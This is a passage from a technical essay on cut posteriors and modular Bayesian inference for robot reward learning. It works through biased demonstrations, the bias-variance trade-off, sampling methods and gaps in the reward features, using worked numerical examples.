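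The term p(D | θ) is the demonstrations' marginal likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under reward θ, averaged over every kind of demonstrator the prior allows. The cut deletes this term. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) call it the feedback term in their review *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, because the suspect data influence the shared parameters only through it.

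In the joystick example, the demonstrations contributed −12 to the log odds of the true reward, so this term was about 160,000 times larger for the wrong reward than for the right one. Deleting it leaves only the five comparisons, which give the true reward a probability of 99.995% no matter how many more demonstrations are collected with the same joystick.

### The cervical cancer data

A standard test case for cuts comes from a study of human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The researchers wanted to know how the rate of cervical cancer in a country depends on how common high-risk HPV is there. They had HPV surveys from 13 countries and counts of cancer cases from the same countries. The structure is the same as in reward learning:

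| Role | Cancer study | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | HPV surveys | Preference comparisons (P) |
| Shared parameters | HPV prevalence in each country | Reward (θ) |
| Suspect data | Counts of cancer cases | Demonstrations (D) |
| Parameters of the suspect module | Intercept and slope of the cancer rate | Demonstrator parameters (λ) |

The survey module assumes that each woman surveyed in country i has the virus with probability θ_i, the country's prevalence. The cancer module, which is wrong for these data, assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate is linear in prevalence, λ₁ + λ₂θ_i, and that the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

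Each country has its own prevalence, so a joint analysis can fit the cancer module better by moving a country's estimated prevalence away from its survey result and towards a value that better fits its cancer count. The slope λ₂ then describes how cancer varies with these distorted prevalences, which is not the relationship of interest. The cut analysis estimates each prevalence from the survey alone, then fits the line.

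Frazier and Nott (2022) show in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* that the cut and joint analyses give very different estimates of the intercept and slope. They also loosened the cancer module by letting the variance be 75 or 150 times the mean. At 150, the counts can scatter twelve times as widely as the Poisson model allows, yet the joint estimates still looked implausible under the cut posterior.

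In reward learning, the corresponding distortion occurs when the learner changes its estimate of what the demonstrator wants until the demonstrations look competent. Its estimates of the demonstrator's habits are then also wrong, because it measures those habits against goals the demonstrator does not have.

### What the demonstrations still contribute

A cut learner still uses the demonstrations to estimate λ. Suppose the designer of the rug-crossing robot adds one parameter to the demonstration model, a push λ toward the short path, so that the log odds of demonstrating the clean path are 2θ − λ. The demonstrator took the clean path in two cases out of ten, which corresponds to log odds of −1.4. Given the true reward, θ = +1, the push that fits best is therefore 2 + 1.4 = 3.4, with a standard error of about 0.8. The designer now knows that the joystick pulls hard toward the rug and can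 repair it, or allow for the pull when the same joystick serves for a task that nobody has compared yet. (This assumes a prior that allows large pushes. If the prior says that pushes are nearly always below 1, the estimate from ten demonstrations will be too small, but the reward will still be right.)

The extra parameter lets the model describe the joystick, but whether it makes the cut unnecessary depends on the prior for the push. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Liu and colleagues. An analyst has 100 unbiased measurements of an unknown quantity and 1,000 measurements that all carry the same bias. The analyst is confident that the bias is small, which Yu and colleagues represent with a prior that has a standard deviation of 0.1. In fact the quantity is 0 and the bias is 1. For a typical sample, the joint posterior puts the quantity near 0.47, with a standard deviation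 of 0.07, and the bias near 0.48. Although the model has a parameter for the right kind of error, the prior makes a large bias so improbable that the joint posterior assigns about half of it to the quantity of interest. The cut posterior puts the quantity near 0 and the bias near 0.91.

The joystick behaves the same way. If the prior for the push is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the joint posterior gives the true reward a probability of about 89% after ten demonstrations. As demonstrations with the same failure rate accumulate, that probability falls towards one in 200,000. Explaining the data takes a push of only −0.6 under the wrong reward but 3.4 under the true reward, which this prior almost rules out.

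#### Demonstrator parameters and the scale of the reward

The most natural choice for λ is the rationality coefficient β_D, but β_D and the reward appear in the demonstration likelihood only as a product. β_D can therefore be estimated from the demonstrations only if something else sets the scale of the reward, and after a cut this has to be the comparisons. The comparisons also determine only the product of the reward and their own coefficient, β_P, so the designer has to fix β_P by convention, and the learner estimates β_D relative to it. If the assumed β_P is twice its real value, the inferred rewards are half as large and the estimate of β_D is twice as large. The ratio of the two coefficients is still correct, so the learner can tell how much more reliable the person is as a judge than as a demonstrator.

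Comparisons can also leave the reward's scale uncertain. Five unanimous answers fit a reward gap of 3 even better than a gap of 1, so if θ can take any value, only the prior limits the size of the gap. The cut posterior carries this uncertainty into β_D by estimating β_D separately for each plausible θ, with smaller estimates where the reward is larger, and keeping all the estimates. A simpler method, the plug-in approach, estimates the shared parameter once and treats it as known. Hutchings, Rumsey and colleagues (2024) warn in *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* that this understates the uncertainty in the other parameters.

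The cut protects the reward under either choice of λ, but the choice also affects what the designer can learn about the demonstrator. If β_D is the only demonstrator parameter, no positive value predicts that the joystick user takes the clean path only 20% of the time, so the estimate falls to near zero. The learner would then conclude that this person acts at random, even though the errors are all in the same direction.

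If the demonstration model has no parameters of its own, cutting the demonstrations is the same as discarding them, because they have nothing left to inform. The cut posterior is then p(θ | P). This was the case in the original joystick example, where the designer fixed β_D at 2. Liu and Goudie (2024) give a medical example in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*. A large study records only a rough substitute for each patient's exposure to some risk, and a small, careful study records both the substitute and the true exposure. Cutting the large study off from the shared parameters makes sense, because its data can still be used to estimate the effect of exposure on health. Cutting off the small study instead would discard its data entirely, because the small study shares all its parameters with the large one.

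### Why a cut counts as a legitimate update

A cut posterior does not come from applying Bayes' theorem to any model of how the data arose, because such a model would make the learner use the demonstrations for θ as well. The usual justification relies on a broader theory of belief updating, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016. They replace the likelihood with a loss function, which measures how badly each parameter value fits the data. The updated belief is the distribution that minimises the expected loss plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, and it works out as

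posterior ∝ prior × exp(−loss)

With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, this is Bayes' theorem. In *Semi-Modular Inference*, Carmona and Nicholls (2020) found the loss that produces the cut posterior. In the notation used here it is

loss(θ, λ) = −log p(P | θ) − log p(D | θ, λ) + log p(D | θ)

The last term removes any posterior weight a reward would gain by making the demonstrations probable. Substituting the loss into the formula and integrating over λ shows why. The demonstration likelihood integrates to p(D | θ), and the last term divides by the same quantity, leaving p(θ) · p(P | θ).

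Carmona and Nicholls also proved that updates with this loss are coherent, meaning the learner ends with the same belief whether it processes the data all at once or in batches. The proof needed a repair because the original theory requires the loss for two batches to be the sum of their separate losses. That requirement fails here because the learner learns something about λ from the first session of demonstrations, which changes how probable the second session is. According to Frazier and Nott's 2022 paper, Nicholls and colleagues extended the theory in 2022 to losses in which each batch's contribution can depend on earlier batches, which covers cuts.

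Yu and colleagues justify the cut differently. Among all distributions over θ and λ whose θ part equals p(θ | P), the cut posterior has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the joint posterior. This divergence is the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the distribution of θ, which the constraint fixes. The second measures the gap between the chosen distribution of λ given θ and the joint posterior's, and it is zero when the two agree, as they do in the cut posterior. The cut therefore changes the joint posterior as little as possible while preventing the demonstrations from influencing the reward.

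Neither argument shows that the cut is more accurate. A designer who cut off the good channel and kept the bad one would be just as coherent. Accuracy depends on module 1. In *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023), Frazier and Nott assume that module 1 is correct and can identify the shared parameters, that module 2 is badly wrong, and that some technical conditions hold. Under these assumptions, the cut posterior concentrates on the true value as data accumulate, while the joint posterior usually concentrates on a different one. With a finite amount of data, the cut posterior's advantage is less clear because its estimate is also less precise.

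Module 1 includes the prior for θ, so a cut does not protect against a wrong prior. *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models* (Tan, Nott and Frazier, 2025) shows this with a version of the biased-measurement example in which the prior for the quantity of interest is centred on 10, far from the truth. The ordinary cut posterior was misleading. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior with the Rényi divergence, which can weaken the influence of a bad prior, gave a reliable answer. For a reward learner, the same warning applies to a strong prior about what people want, and to a reward function that leaves out something the person cares about.

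### More than two channels

A learner such as MAVRL has four channels, and the designer may distrust more than one. Liu and Goudie extend cuts to any number of modules. Their method starts from a graph of the model, with arrows from parameters to the data they help generate. The analyst divides the data into groups. Each group's module includes every parameter reached by following the arrows backwards from its data, stopping at data from another group. If some parameters feed into the data of two modules, the analyst can choose which module informs them, normally the more trustworthy one. To create more than two modules, the analyst splits an existing module and repeats the procedure.

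Suppose the designer trusts comparisons but not demonstrations or stop signals (S), and each suspect channel has parameters of its own. The cut posterior is then

p(θ | P) · p(λ_D | θ, D) · p(λ_S | θ, S)

If the designer also trusts the stop signals, the first and third factors combine into p(θ | P, S). The problem is harder when one misunderstanding, such as a wrong idea of how quickly the robot can brake, affects both how the person demonstrates and when they press the stop button. The two suspect channels then share a parameter, and the designer has to decide whether to learn it from the demonstrations or the stop signals before fitting the rest of the other channel's model.

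Sometimes nobody knows which data are suspect. Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels*. Astronomers measure the expansion of the universe with exploding stars called type Ia supernovae, but their samples also contain other types of supernova that are hard to model. In a full Bayesian analysis, a bad model of the other types would influence both the classification and the cosmology. Autenrieth and colleagues instead take class probabilities from a separate classifier and hold them fixed. They draw random labels from these probabilities, fit the cosmological model only to the objects labelled type Ia, repeat this many times, and average the resulting posteriors. The same procedure would suit a pool of demonstrations in which an unknown share came from the faulty joystick, if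 something other than the reward model, such as a log of controller faults, could supply the probabilities.

### Computing a cut posterior

The posterior for θ given the comparisons needs no new methods, and a designer who wants only the reward can stop there. The difficulty lies in sampling θ and λ together. The cut posterior's density is

p_cut(θ, λ | P, D) ∝ p(θ) · p(P | θ) · p(λ | θ) · p(D | θ, λ) / p(D | θ)

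Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard tool, samples from a distribution by taking a long chain of random steps. Each step here would require evaluating p(D | θ), an integral over λ that rarely has a closed form.

#### Why the obvious sampler fails

The Gibbs sampler, a popular kind of MCMC, avoids working with the whole density by updating one set of parameters at a time. It draws θ given the current λ, then λ given the new θ, and repeats. Adding a cut looks easy, since the sampler can leave out the demonstration likelihood when it draws θ. The cut function in the statistical software OpenBUGS works this way, and the manual compares it to a valve.

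The method is correct if the sampler can draw λ exactly from p(λ | θ, D). Usually it cannot, so it takes a Metropolis step instead, proposing a small random change to λ and then accepting or rejecting it. This works in ordinary MCMC because every step preserves the same joint distribution. After a cut, the two updates no longer preserve the same joint distribution, and Plummer showed that the sampler's long-run distribution then depends on how it proposes changes to λ.

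A normal example shows how large the error can be. Suppose for any given θ, λ has a standard deviation of 1 around a centre that depends on θ, and the centre varies with a standard deviation of 2 as θ varies. The correct standard deviation of λ is then √(1 + 4), or about 2.2. If the steps in λ are very small, λ moves too slowly to follow the centre as θ changes. It stays near the average centre with a standard deviation of about 1, and running the sampler for longer does not correct this.

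#### Nested sampling

The standard remedy is to give λ time to catch up. Carmona and Nicholls describe the procedure, which for a reward learner would go as follows:

1. Run an ordinary sampler on the comparisons and keep, say, 1,000 draws of θ.
2. Take the first draw, hold it fixed, and run a separate chain for λ on the demonstrations, long enough to forget its starting point (say 500 steps).
3. Keep only the last value of λ and pair it with that θ.
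4. Repeat for the other 999 draws.

This produces 1,000 pairs from the cut posterior and takes 500,000 updates of λ, though the separate chains can run in parallel. The slowest part of computing a demonstration likelihood is usually solving a planning problem to find Q_θ, the long-run value of each action. If λ is a rationality coefficient or a push, Q_θ does not depend on it, so the learner has to plan only once for each θ, 1,000 times in all. If λ includes the discount factor or how many steps ahead the person plans, the learner has to plan again at every update.

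Several methods reduce the computation. Frazier and Nott (2022) prove that, with enough data, λ given θ is approximately normal, with a mean and variance that change with θ, so a quick calculation can replace each inner chain. In the cancer example, the approximation came close to a nearly exact method. Hutchings and colleagues run the inner chains for only a few values of the shared parameter and train a statistical model to predict the results for the rest. They also review Plummer's method, which moves the shared parameter from each value to the next through many small steps, updating the other parameters along the way. It can work well, but users have to find the number of steps by trial and error.

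#### Variational and neural cuts

Variational inference, which MAVRL also uses, replaces sampling with optimisation. Yu and colleagues first fit an approximate distribution q(θ) to the comparisons and freeze it. They then fit q(λ | θ) by maximising the ordinary variational objective for the joint posterior. The troublesome term p(D | θ) drops out because, with q(θ) frozen, it only adds a constant. They report that this was at least about ten times faster than MCMC. However, a version that treated θ and λ as independent gave the right distribution for the shared parameter θ but understated the uncertainty in λ.

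In *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025) remove more of the restrictions. Their method, NeVI-Cut, trains a neural network to turn a value of the shared parameter and random noise into a draw of the other parameters. The network can represent skewed distributions and distributions with several peaks. Training requires draws of the shared parameter, but not the data or model that produced them. One group could therefore publish draws of a reward learned from confidential comparisons, and another could use them to study how people demonstrate. The second group's demonstrations could not alter the reward.

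### Cutting MAVRL's demonstrations

No published study appears to apply a cut to reward learning, so what follows is a proposal that nobody has tested. MAVRL is a natural candidate because Baur and colleagues train it on a single objective with a separate likelihood for each feedback type. With w for the weights of the reward encoder and v for the weights of the network that supplies the Q-values, the objective has the form

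F(w, v) = A(w) + B(v) + c · C(w, v)

A contains the likelihoods of the trusted channels and the penalty for departing from the prior. B is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which depends on the Q-values. C is the term that keeps the Q-values consistent with the encoder's rewards, and c is its coefficient. Training adjusts w and v along the gradient of F to increase F.

To make the cut, the designer has to block the gradient of the consistency term C with respect to w, because the demonstrations reach the encoder only through that term. Blocking the gradient of the demonstration likelihood B, the more obvious choice, has no effect because B does not depend on w. Deep-learning libraries provide a stop-gradient operation for this, which passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Song and colleagues note that Carmona and Nicholls used it in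 2022 to learn both parts of a variational cut at the same time.

A toy version of the objective makes the effect visible. Let w be the encoder's reward gap between the clean path and the short one, and v the corresponding gap in Q-values. The two should be equal, since the person makes only one choice. The comparisons favour a gap of 1. The joystick demonstrations favour −0.7, the value at which someone with β_D = 2 takes the clean path 20% of the time. Suppose each term is a squared distance with equal weight:

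F = −½(w − 1)² − ½(v + 0.7)² − ½(w − v)²

Setting the gradients to zero gives the point where training settles.

| What the designer blocks | Encoder's gap (w) | Q-network's gap (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| Gradient of B to the encoder | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| Gradient of C to the encoder | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Gradient of C to the encoder and of B to the Q-network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row the encoder has the right reward, but the Q-network is still a compromise between that reward and the demonstrations. A robot acting on these Q-values would be almost indifferent to the rug. Training a new policy on the encoder's reward avoids this, but the demonstrator parameters would still be wrong, because the Q-network already accounts for half of the joystick's push. Fitting 2v − λ to the demonstrations would give a push of about 1.7 instead of 3.4. A proper cut therefore needs the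 arrangement in the last row, where the encoder learns from the trusted channels, the Q-network learns only from the encoder's rewards, and the demonstrations train only λ. With v at 1, the same fit gives the full push of 3.4.

A shared Q-network can also leak information from the demonstrations to the reward in a less noticeable way. Suppose the designer trusts the stop signals, and their likelihood also depends on Q-values, for example because people press the button when they expect the robot's next few steps to go badly. The stop signals then need an open path from the Q-network to the encoder, so the designer cannot block the gradient of C. If the demonstrations train the same Q-network, they also influence the reward through that path. Using two Q-networks would solve this, one for the trusted channels with its path to the encoder open, and one for the demonstrations with its path blocked.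 The encoder also must not share any layers with a network that the demonstrations train.

Blocking gradients does not by itself carry uncertainty about the reward over to λ. A Q-network that gives the same value for an action whichever reward the encoder samples leads to the plug-in approach and its overconfidence. If the uncertainty matters, the designer can draw a few hundred rewards from the trained encoder, compute Q-values for each, and fit λ separately to each set, as in nested sampling. Training the encoder first and adding the demonstrations afterwards would also be the simplest way to cut, since the demonstrations cannot change a frozen encoder. The stop-gradient version is mainly useful when the designer wants a single training run or wants to let part of the gradient through.

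The designer can test for leaks by training the system twice from the same random seed, once with the real demonstrations and once with the same number of nonsense ones. If the cut is complete, the two encoders will be identical, apart from any randomness in the hardware. This would also expose less obvious leaks, such as a limit on the gradient's total size, which shrinks the encoder's steps when the demonstrations produce a large gradient. The test has to include any automatic search for settings like c, because a search that favours a good fit to the demonstrations will choose an encoder that suits them.

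## What a cut costs and when it pays

A cut keeps a wrong demonstration model from distorting the reward, but it also discards all the correct information in the demonstrations. When the model is only slightly wrong, the learner can lose more accuracy by ignoring the demonstrations than by trusting them.

If we estimated the reward many times, each time from fresh comparisons and demonstrations, the average error of the estimates would be their bias, and their scatter around their own average would be their variance. The expected squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared bias plus the variance. Cutting the demonstrations lowers the bias and raises the variance, so it helps only if the squared bias falls by more than the variance rises.

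### The large-sample result

Frazier and Nott gave the first formal proof of this trade-off for cut posteriors. They take the posterior mean as the estimate and let n stand for the amount of data. As n grows, the estimation errors, multiplied by √n, approach these normal distributions:

joint posterior, θ and λ together: N(I⁻¹η, I⁻¹)

cut posterior, θ only: N(0, I_P⁻¹)

N(m, V) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance V. I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data from both channels determine the parameters, and I_P is the information in the comparisons alone. The vector η measures the misspecification. It is the average slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter values, scaled by √n, and is zero when the model is correct.

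The joint posterior has the smallest possible variance, but it has a bias of I⁻¹η, where η is unknown. The cut posterior has no bias in the reward, but its variance is usually larger. Its 95% credible intervals contain the true reward in about 95% of repetitions, while the joint posterior's intervals do not have this coverage when its estimate is biased.

The proof assumes local misspecification. Frazier and Nott suppose that the real distribution of the data equals the assumed one multiplied by 1 + c(z)/√n, where n is the sample size and c(z) is a fixed distortion that depends on the observation z. The model's error therefore shrinks as the data accumulate. This is unrealistic, since a joystick's bias doesn't shrink when more people use it, but it keeps the comparison from being trivial. If the error were fixed, the cut posterior would always be better with enough data. If the bias shrank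 faster than the standard errors, which fall in proportion to 1/√n, the joint posterior would always be better. When bias and standard error shrink at the same rate, their ratio is the same at every sample size, so a designer remains unsure which posterior is better however much data there is. Someone with a finite dataset and a roughly correct model faces the same uncertainty.

As before, the cut's guarantee also depends on the preference model being right.

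The cut estimate of the demonstrator parameters λ is generally biased, because it still relies on a wrong model of the demonstrations. Cutting can even increase this bias, although Frazier and Nott state that it reduces the squared bias in λ. For example, suppose the comparisons measure θ, the demonstrations supply one measurement of θ + λ and another of λ, and all three are equally precise. If the measurement of θ + λ is 3 units too high, the joint posterior overestimates both θ and λ by 1. The cut gets θ right but overestimates λ by 1.5, because more of the error now goes into λ. A designer who mainly wants to study the demonstrator could therefore do worse by cutting.

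### The break-even bias

With a single reward parameter the trade-off reduces to a simple rule, which Frazier and Nott do not state but which follows from the same reasoning. Let the comparisons alone estimate θ without bias and with variance v_P. Let the demonstrations alone estimate it with variance v_D and bias b. If both estimates are roughly normal and the prior is flat, the joint posterior averages them, giving the demonstrations the weight

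w = v_P / (v_P + v_D)

The expected squared errors are then

cut: v_P

joint: w²b² + v_P v_D / (v_P + v_D)

With no bias, the joint posterior's error is lower by v_P²/(v_P + v_D), which is the price of the cut. With a bias, the joint posterior's error rises by w²b², or v_P²b²/(v_P + v_D)². Setting the two amounts equal gives the break-even point. The cut has the lower expected squared error exactly when

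b² > v_P + v_D

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two channels' estimates. The cut is therefore worth making once the bias exceeds one standard deviation of the difference that chance alone would produce. A bias of about that size is hard to detect.

If v_P = 0.04 and v_D = 0.0025, the break-even bias is √(0.04 + 0.0025), or about 0.206. By the earlier formula for a channel's weight, 25 close comparisons with a coefficient of 2 would give this v_P, and 16 close demonstrated steps with a coefficient of 10 would give this v_D.

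| Bias of the demonstrations | Cut error | Joint error | Coverage of the joint 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 51% |
| 0.206 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.082 | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.224 | under 0.1% |

If the demonstrations are unbiased, cutting them makes the squared error 17 times as large, and the designer would need 400 more comparisons to make up for the loss. But at a bias of 0.5, cutting them reduces the error by more than four fifths.

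The last column shows why squared error cannot be the only criterion. At a bias of 0.1, the joint estimate is much more accurate than the cut estimate, yet its 95% interval contains the true value only about half the time. The interval is narrow because the learner treats the demonstrations as good evidence, and their bias shifts its center slightly away from the true value. At the break-even point, where the two methods are equally accurate, the joint estimate's bias is √(v_P/v_D) times its posterior standard deviation, or four times in this example. The joint posterior is therefore more overconfident at that point when the demonstrations are more precise relative to the preferences. This might be acceptable for a robot that only has to act on its best guess, but not for one that asks for help when it is unsure, because it will rarely ask when it is wrong.

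More data lowers the break-even point, but how far depends on the type of data. Extra demonstrations can lower it only to √v_P (0.2 in this example) because the comparisons' own uncertainty remains, while four times as many comparisons lower it to 0.112. A bias that is tolerable early in a project can therefore justify a cut once people have answered more comparison questions.

Cutting the joystick demonstrations clearly helps. They imply a reward gap of −0.7 when the true gap is 1, so the squared bias is 2.9, while v_P + v_D is only about 0.4 with ten comparisons and ten demonstrations. The rule matters more for someone like the driver who leaves a slightly small gap, where the squared bias could be above or below v_P + v_D.

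So far the learner has known how noisy the demonstrations are. If it assumes a variance a while the real one is v_D, the same algebra shows that the cut pays when

b² + v_D > v_P + 2a

Cutting an unbiased demonstrator can therefore help if the learner underestimates the demonstrator's variance by enough. With a = 0.0025 and v_P = 0.04, cutting helps when the real variance exceeds 0.045, or 18 times the assumed one.

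### The biased-mean simulation

Frazier and Nott tested the trade-off by adapting the problem of the 100 good measurements and 1,000 biased ones, which Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009) introduced in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*. They changed it because the original is too easy, with the cut doing better even at moderate bias. In the version with a bias of 1, the prior on the bias has a standard deviation of 0.1, which in effect gives the suspect measurements an assumed variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.01 for the trusted ones. Under the general rule above, the break-even bias is then about 0.18, far below 1.

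The new version keeps the same numbers of observations. The analyst assumes that the suspect observations have the same mean as the trusted ones, with normal errors of unknown variance, and includes no parameter for bias. But some of the suspect errors come from a distribution centred on −0.25 instead of 0. Frazier and Nott varied the probability of such an error, the contamination level, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05, and simulated 1,000 datasets at each level. They ran the experiment once with a single unknown mean and once with five.

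The table gives selected results for one mean. Each squared error, in thousandths, is the sum of the squared bias and the average posterior variance that Frazier and Nott report. The cut's error is 10.0 and its coverage is about 94% at every level.

| Contamination | Joint bias | Joint squared error | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.013 | 0.3 | 75.4% |
| 0.20 | −0.026 | 0.8 | 31.0% |
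| 0.30 | −0.038 | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| 0.45 | −0.057 | 3.3 | 0% |
| 0.60 | −0.075 | 5.8 | 0% |
| 0.75 | −0.094 | 8.9 | 0% |
| 0.80 | −0.100 | 10.1 | 0% |
| 0.90 | −0.113 | 12.8 | 0% |

(The biases are about −0.125 times the contamination level, half of what the −0.25 shift alone would give, probably because the simulation also scaled the errors by one half.)

The joint posterior is more accurate than the cut posterior until the contamination reaches a value between 0.75 and 0.80. This agrees with the break-even rule. The trusted observations alone have a variance of about 0.0099 and the suspect ones add very little, so the two methods should be equally accurate at a bias of about 0.10.

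Up to a contamination of 0.75, keeping the suspect data gives more accurate estimates than the cut does, but the joint posterior's credible intervals are already unreliable at 0.10. At 0.45, the joint posterior's squared error is a third of the cut's, yet none of its 1,000 credible intervals contains the true value.

With five means, the accuracy results are similar, and the crossover comes between 0.80 and 0.85. The joint posterior's coverage looks better than before, at 99.6% for a contamination of 0.10 and 74.4% for 0.30, though it falls to zero at 0.60. This improvement is hard to trust because the reported joint variance is about five times as large with five means, even though each mean has the same amount of data in both experiments. The intervals may be wider only because of how the simulation computed them. A semi-modular posterior, which blends the cut and joint posteriors, had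 a lower squared error than the cut throughout.

### Unequal stakes

In the one-parameter case, a cut adds at most v_P to the expected squared error, because v_P is the entire expected squared error when using the comparisons alone. There is no upper limit on how much a cut can reduce the error, since the joint posterior's error grows with the square of the bias.

Another of Frazier and Nott's simulations shows how lopsided this can be. It has 100 groups with J measurements each, and the goal is to learn how much the measurements vary within a group. The suspect module assumes that the groups' means follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but one group's mean is an outlier at 50/J. For that group, the table gives 100 times the average squared distance between the truth and draws from each posterior, over 500 simulated datasets.

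| Measurements per group (J) | Joint | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,679 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.69 | 3.58 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.258 |

With five measurements per group (J = 5), which makes the outlier most extreme, the joint posterior's error is more than 800 times the cut posterior's. The joint posterior does better only at J = 20, by 11%. Frazier and Nott say it becomes the more accurate choice as J increases, but in their results it is slightly less accurate than the cut posterior at J = 50 and J = 100.

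This asymmetry is a reason to cut when a designer has no idea how large the bias might be. It is a weaker reason when v_P is large, because the upper limit on the harm from cutting is then large too.

### When the suspect data are the most informative

Financial economists face the same choice with option prices. Maneesoonthorn, Frazier and Martin (2026), in *Fast Approximate Modular Inference for Option Price Prediction*, study a standard model of a share price whose volatility changes over time. Three parameters describe the volatility's long-run level, how quickly it returns to that level, and how erratically it moves. A fourth, the risk premium, affects only option prices. The data are option prices, daily returns, and a measure of volatility computed from prices within each day.

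The part most likely to be wrong is the statistical model of how traded option prices deviate from theory, which analysts choose more or less arbitrarily. A standard cut would therefore learn the three volatility parameters from the share prices and use the options only for the risk premium. Maneesoonthorn and colleagues call the resulting loss of information a "substantial cost", because options close to expiry contain a good deal of evidence about the share price process.

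They measured it by simulating 1,000 days of data, with 147 option contracts a day, and estimating the parameters from the first 500 days. They replaced each data source with summary statistics so they could choose which source informed which parameters, and tried 42 arrangements. They scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 by how much posterior probability it put close to the true values. The prior alone would score 0.275.

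| Arrangement | Rank of 42 | Score | Coverage of 80% forecast intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options inform everything except the long-run level, which is estimated last | 1 | 0.944 | 82.0% |
| Standard cut: options inform only the risk premium | 37 | 0.614 | 77.3% |
| Daily returns alone inform all three volatility parameters | 42 | 0.409 | 66.9% |

Keeping the option prices away from the volatility parameters was thus one of the worst choices available. But the simulated option prices followed the theoretical model without pricing errors, so the experiment measured the harm a cut does when there is nothing to protect against, the equivalent of b = 0. It also compared cuts only with one another, not with the full joint posterior, which Maneesoonthorn and colleagues estimate would have taken more than a year to compute.

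In a further test, the option prices had errors that grew with time to expiry. The 80% forecast intervals from the best arrangement and from a likelihood-based version of the standard cut then contained the later price almost equally often (79.6% and 79.5% of the time). For options with 60 days to run, where the errors were largest, the standard cut did slightly better (69.6% against 67.7%). The two methods also processed the data differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but the large advantage from using the option prices more widely did not show up in the forecasts once those prices were biased.

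In reward learning, demonstrations can be like the option prices. They may be the most informative source even if their model is the least trustworthy, particularly when people have answered only a few comparisons.

### Reward features that the comparisons do not cover

Rewards usually have many parameters, and the comparisons may give good estimates of some and no information about others. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time taken, contact with the rug and closeness to a stairwell. A preference answer depends only on the difference in reward between the two paths, so if both paths in every pair pass equally close to the stairwell, the preference likelihood doesn't depend on the stairwell weight. After a cut, the learner's belief about that weight is then just the prior, provided the prior treats the weights as independent.

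The break-even rule still applies, but the prior's variance takes the place of v_P. If the prior has a variance of 1 and is a fair summary of what people want, the break-even bias for the stairwell is about 1, compared with 0.2 for a feature that the comparisons cover. Demonstrations with a bias of 0.5, which were well worth cutting in the earlier example, reduce the expected squared error for the stairwell from 1 to 0.25. In this situation, according to *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025), a limited contribution from a misspecified module can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias.

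A wide posterior does not make the robot cautious here. Expected reward is linear in the weights, so a robot that maximises it behaves as if each weight equalled its posterior mean. If the prior for the stairwell weight is centred on zero, the robot will take a shortcut along the edge whenever that saves a second, however uncertain it is about the weight. More comparisons of the same kind will never change this. A missing feature therefore not only widens the interval but also leaves the designer's prior to determine the robot's behaviour.

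#### How gaps arise

Gaps are easy to create by accident. Larian and colleagues ran experiments in grid worlds where the true reward gave contact with lava a weight of −8 and every other feature a weight between −2 and −0.05. When they chose the queries at random, emergency stops were more informative about the reward than comparisons, because people press the stop button just before the robot enters lava. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differ in lava contact, so many comparisons were uninformative about the most important weight. Demonstrations still worked comparatively well, since a person who walks around the lava implicitly rejects every path through it.

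A subtler gap appears when two features always change together. If the faster path is also nearer the stairwell in every pair, the comparisons determine a combination of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even unlimited feedback cannot determine the weights along any direction that is not spanned by the feature differences between all pairs of possible paths in an environment.

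The theorem covers every type of feedback in that environment, including demonstrations, so it also limits how much information a cut can lose. If no path in the room comes near a stairwell, cutting the demonstrations loses no information about stairwells. A cut loses information only when the demonstrations covered differences that the comparisons missed, either because the designer asked about the wrong pairs or because the demonstrations came from other rooms.

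*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that unlimited comparisons between all possible paths through an environment completely determine the optimal policy there, provided the person sees everything that happens and chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts. Several reward functions may still fit the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that such ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, the stairwell's weight can stay undetermined in the reward for a robot that will never work near stairs, but the same ambiguity becomes dangerous if the owner moves the robot to a house with a staircase.

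#### Putting a number on a gap

Skalse and colleagues' criterion gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how bad the ambiguity is. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out some rewards. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set, which more feedback can only shrink. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action whose worst loss over the set is smallest, and use that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

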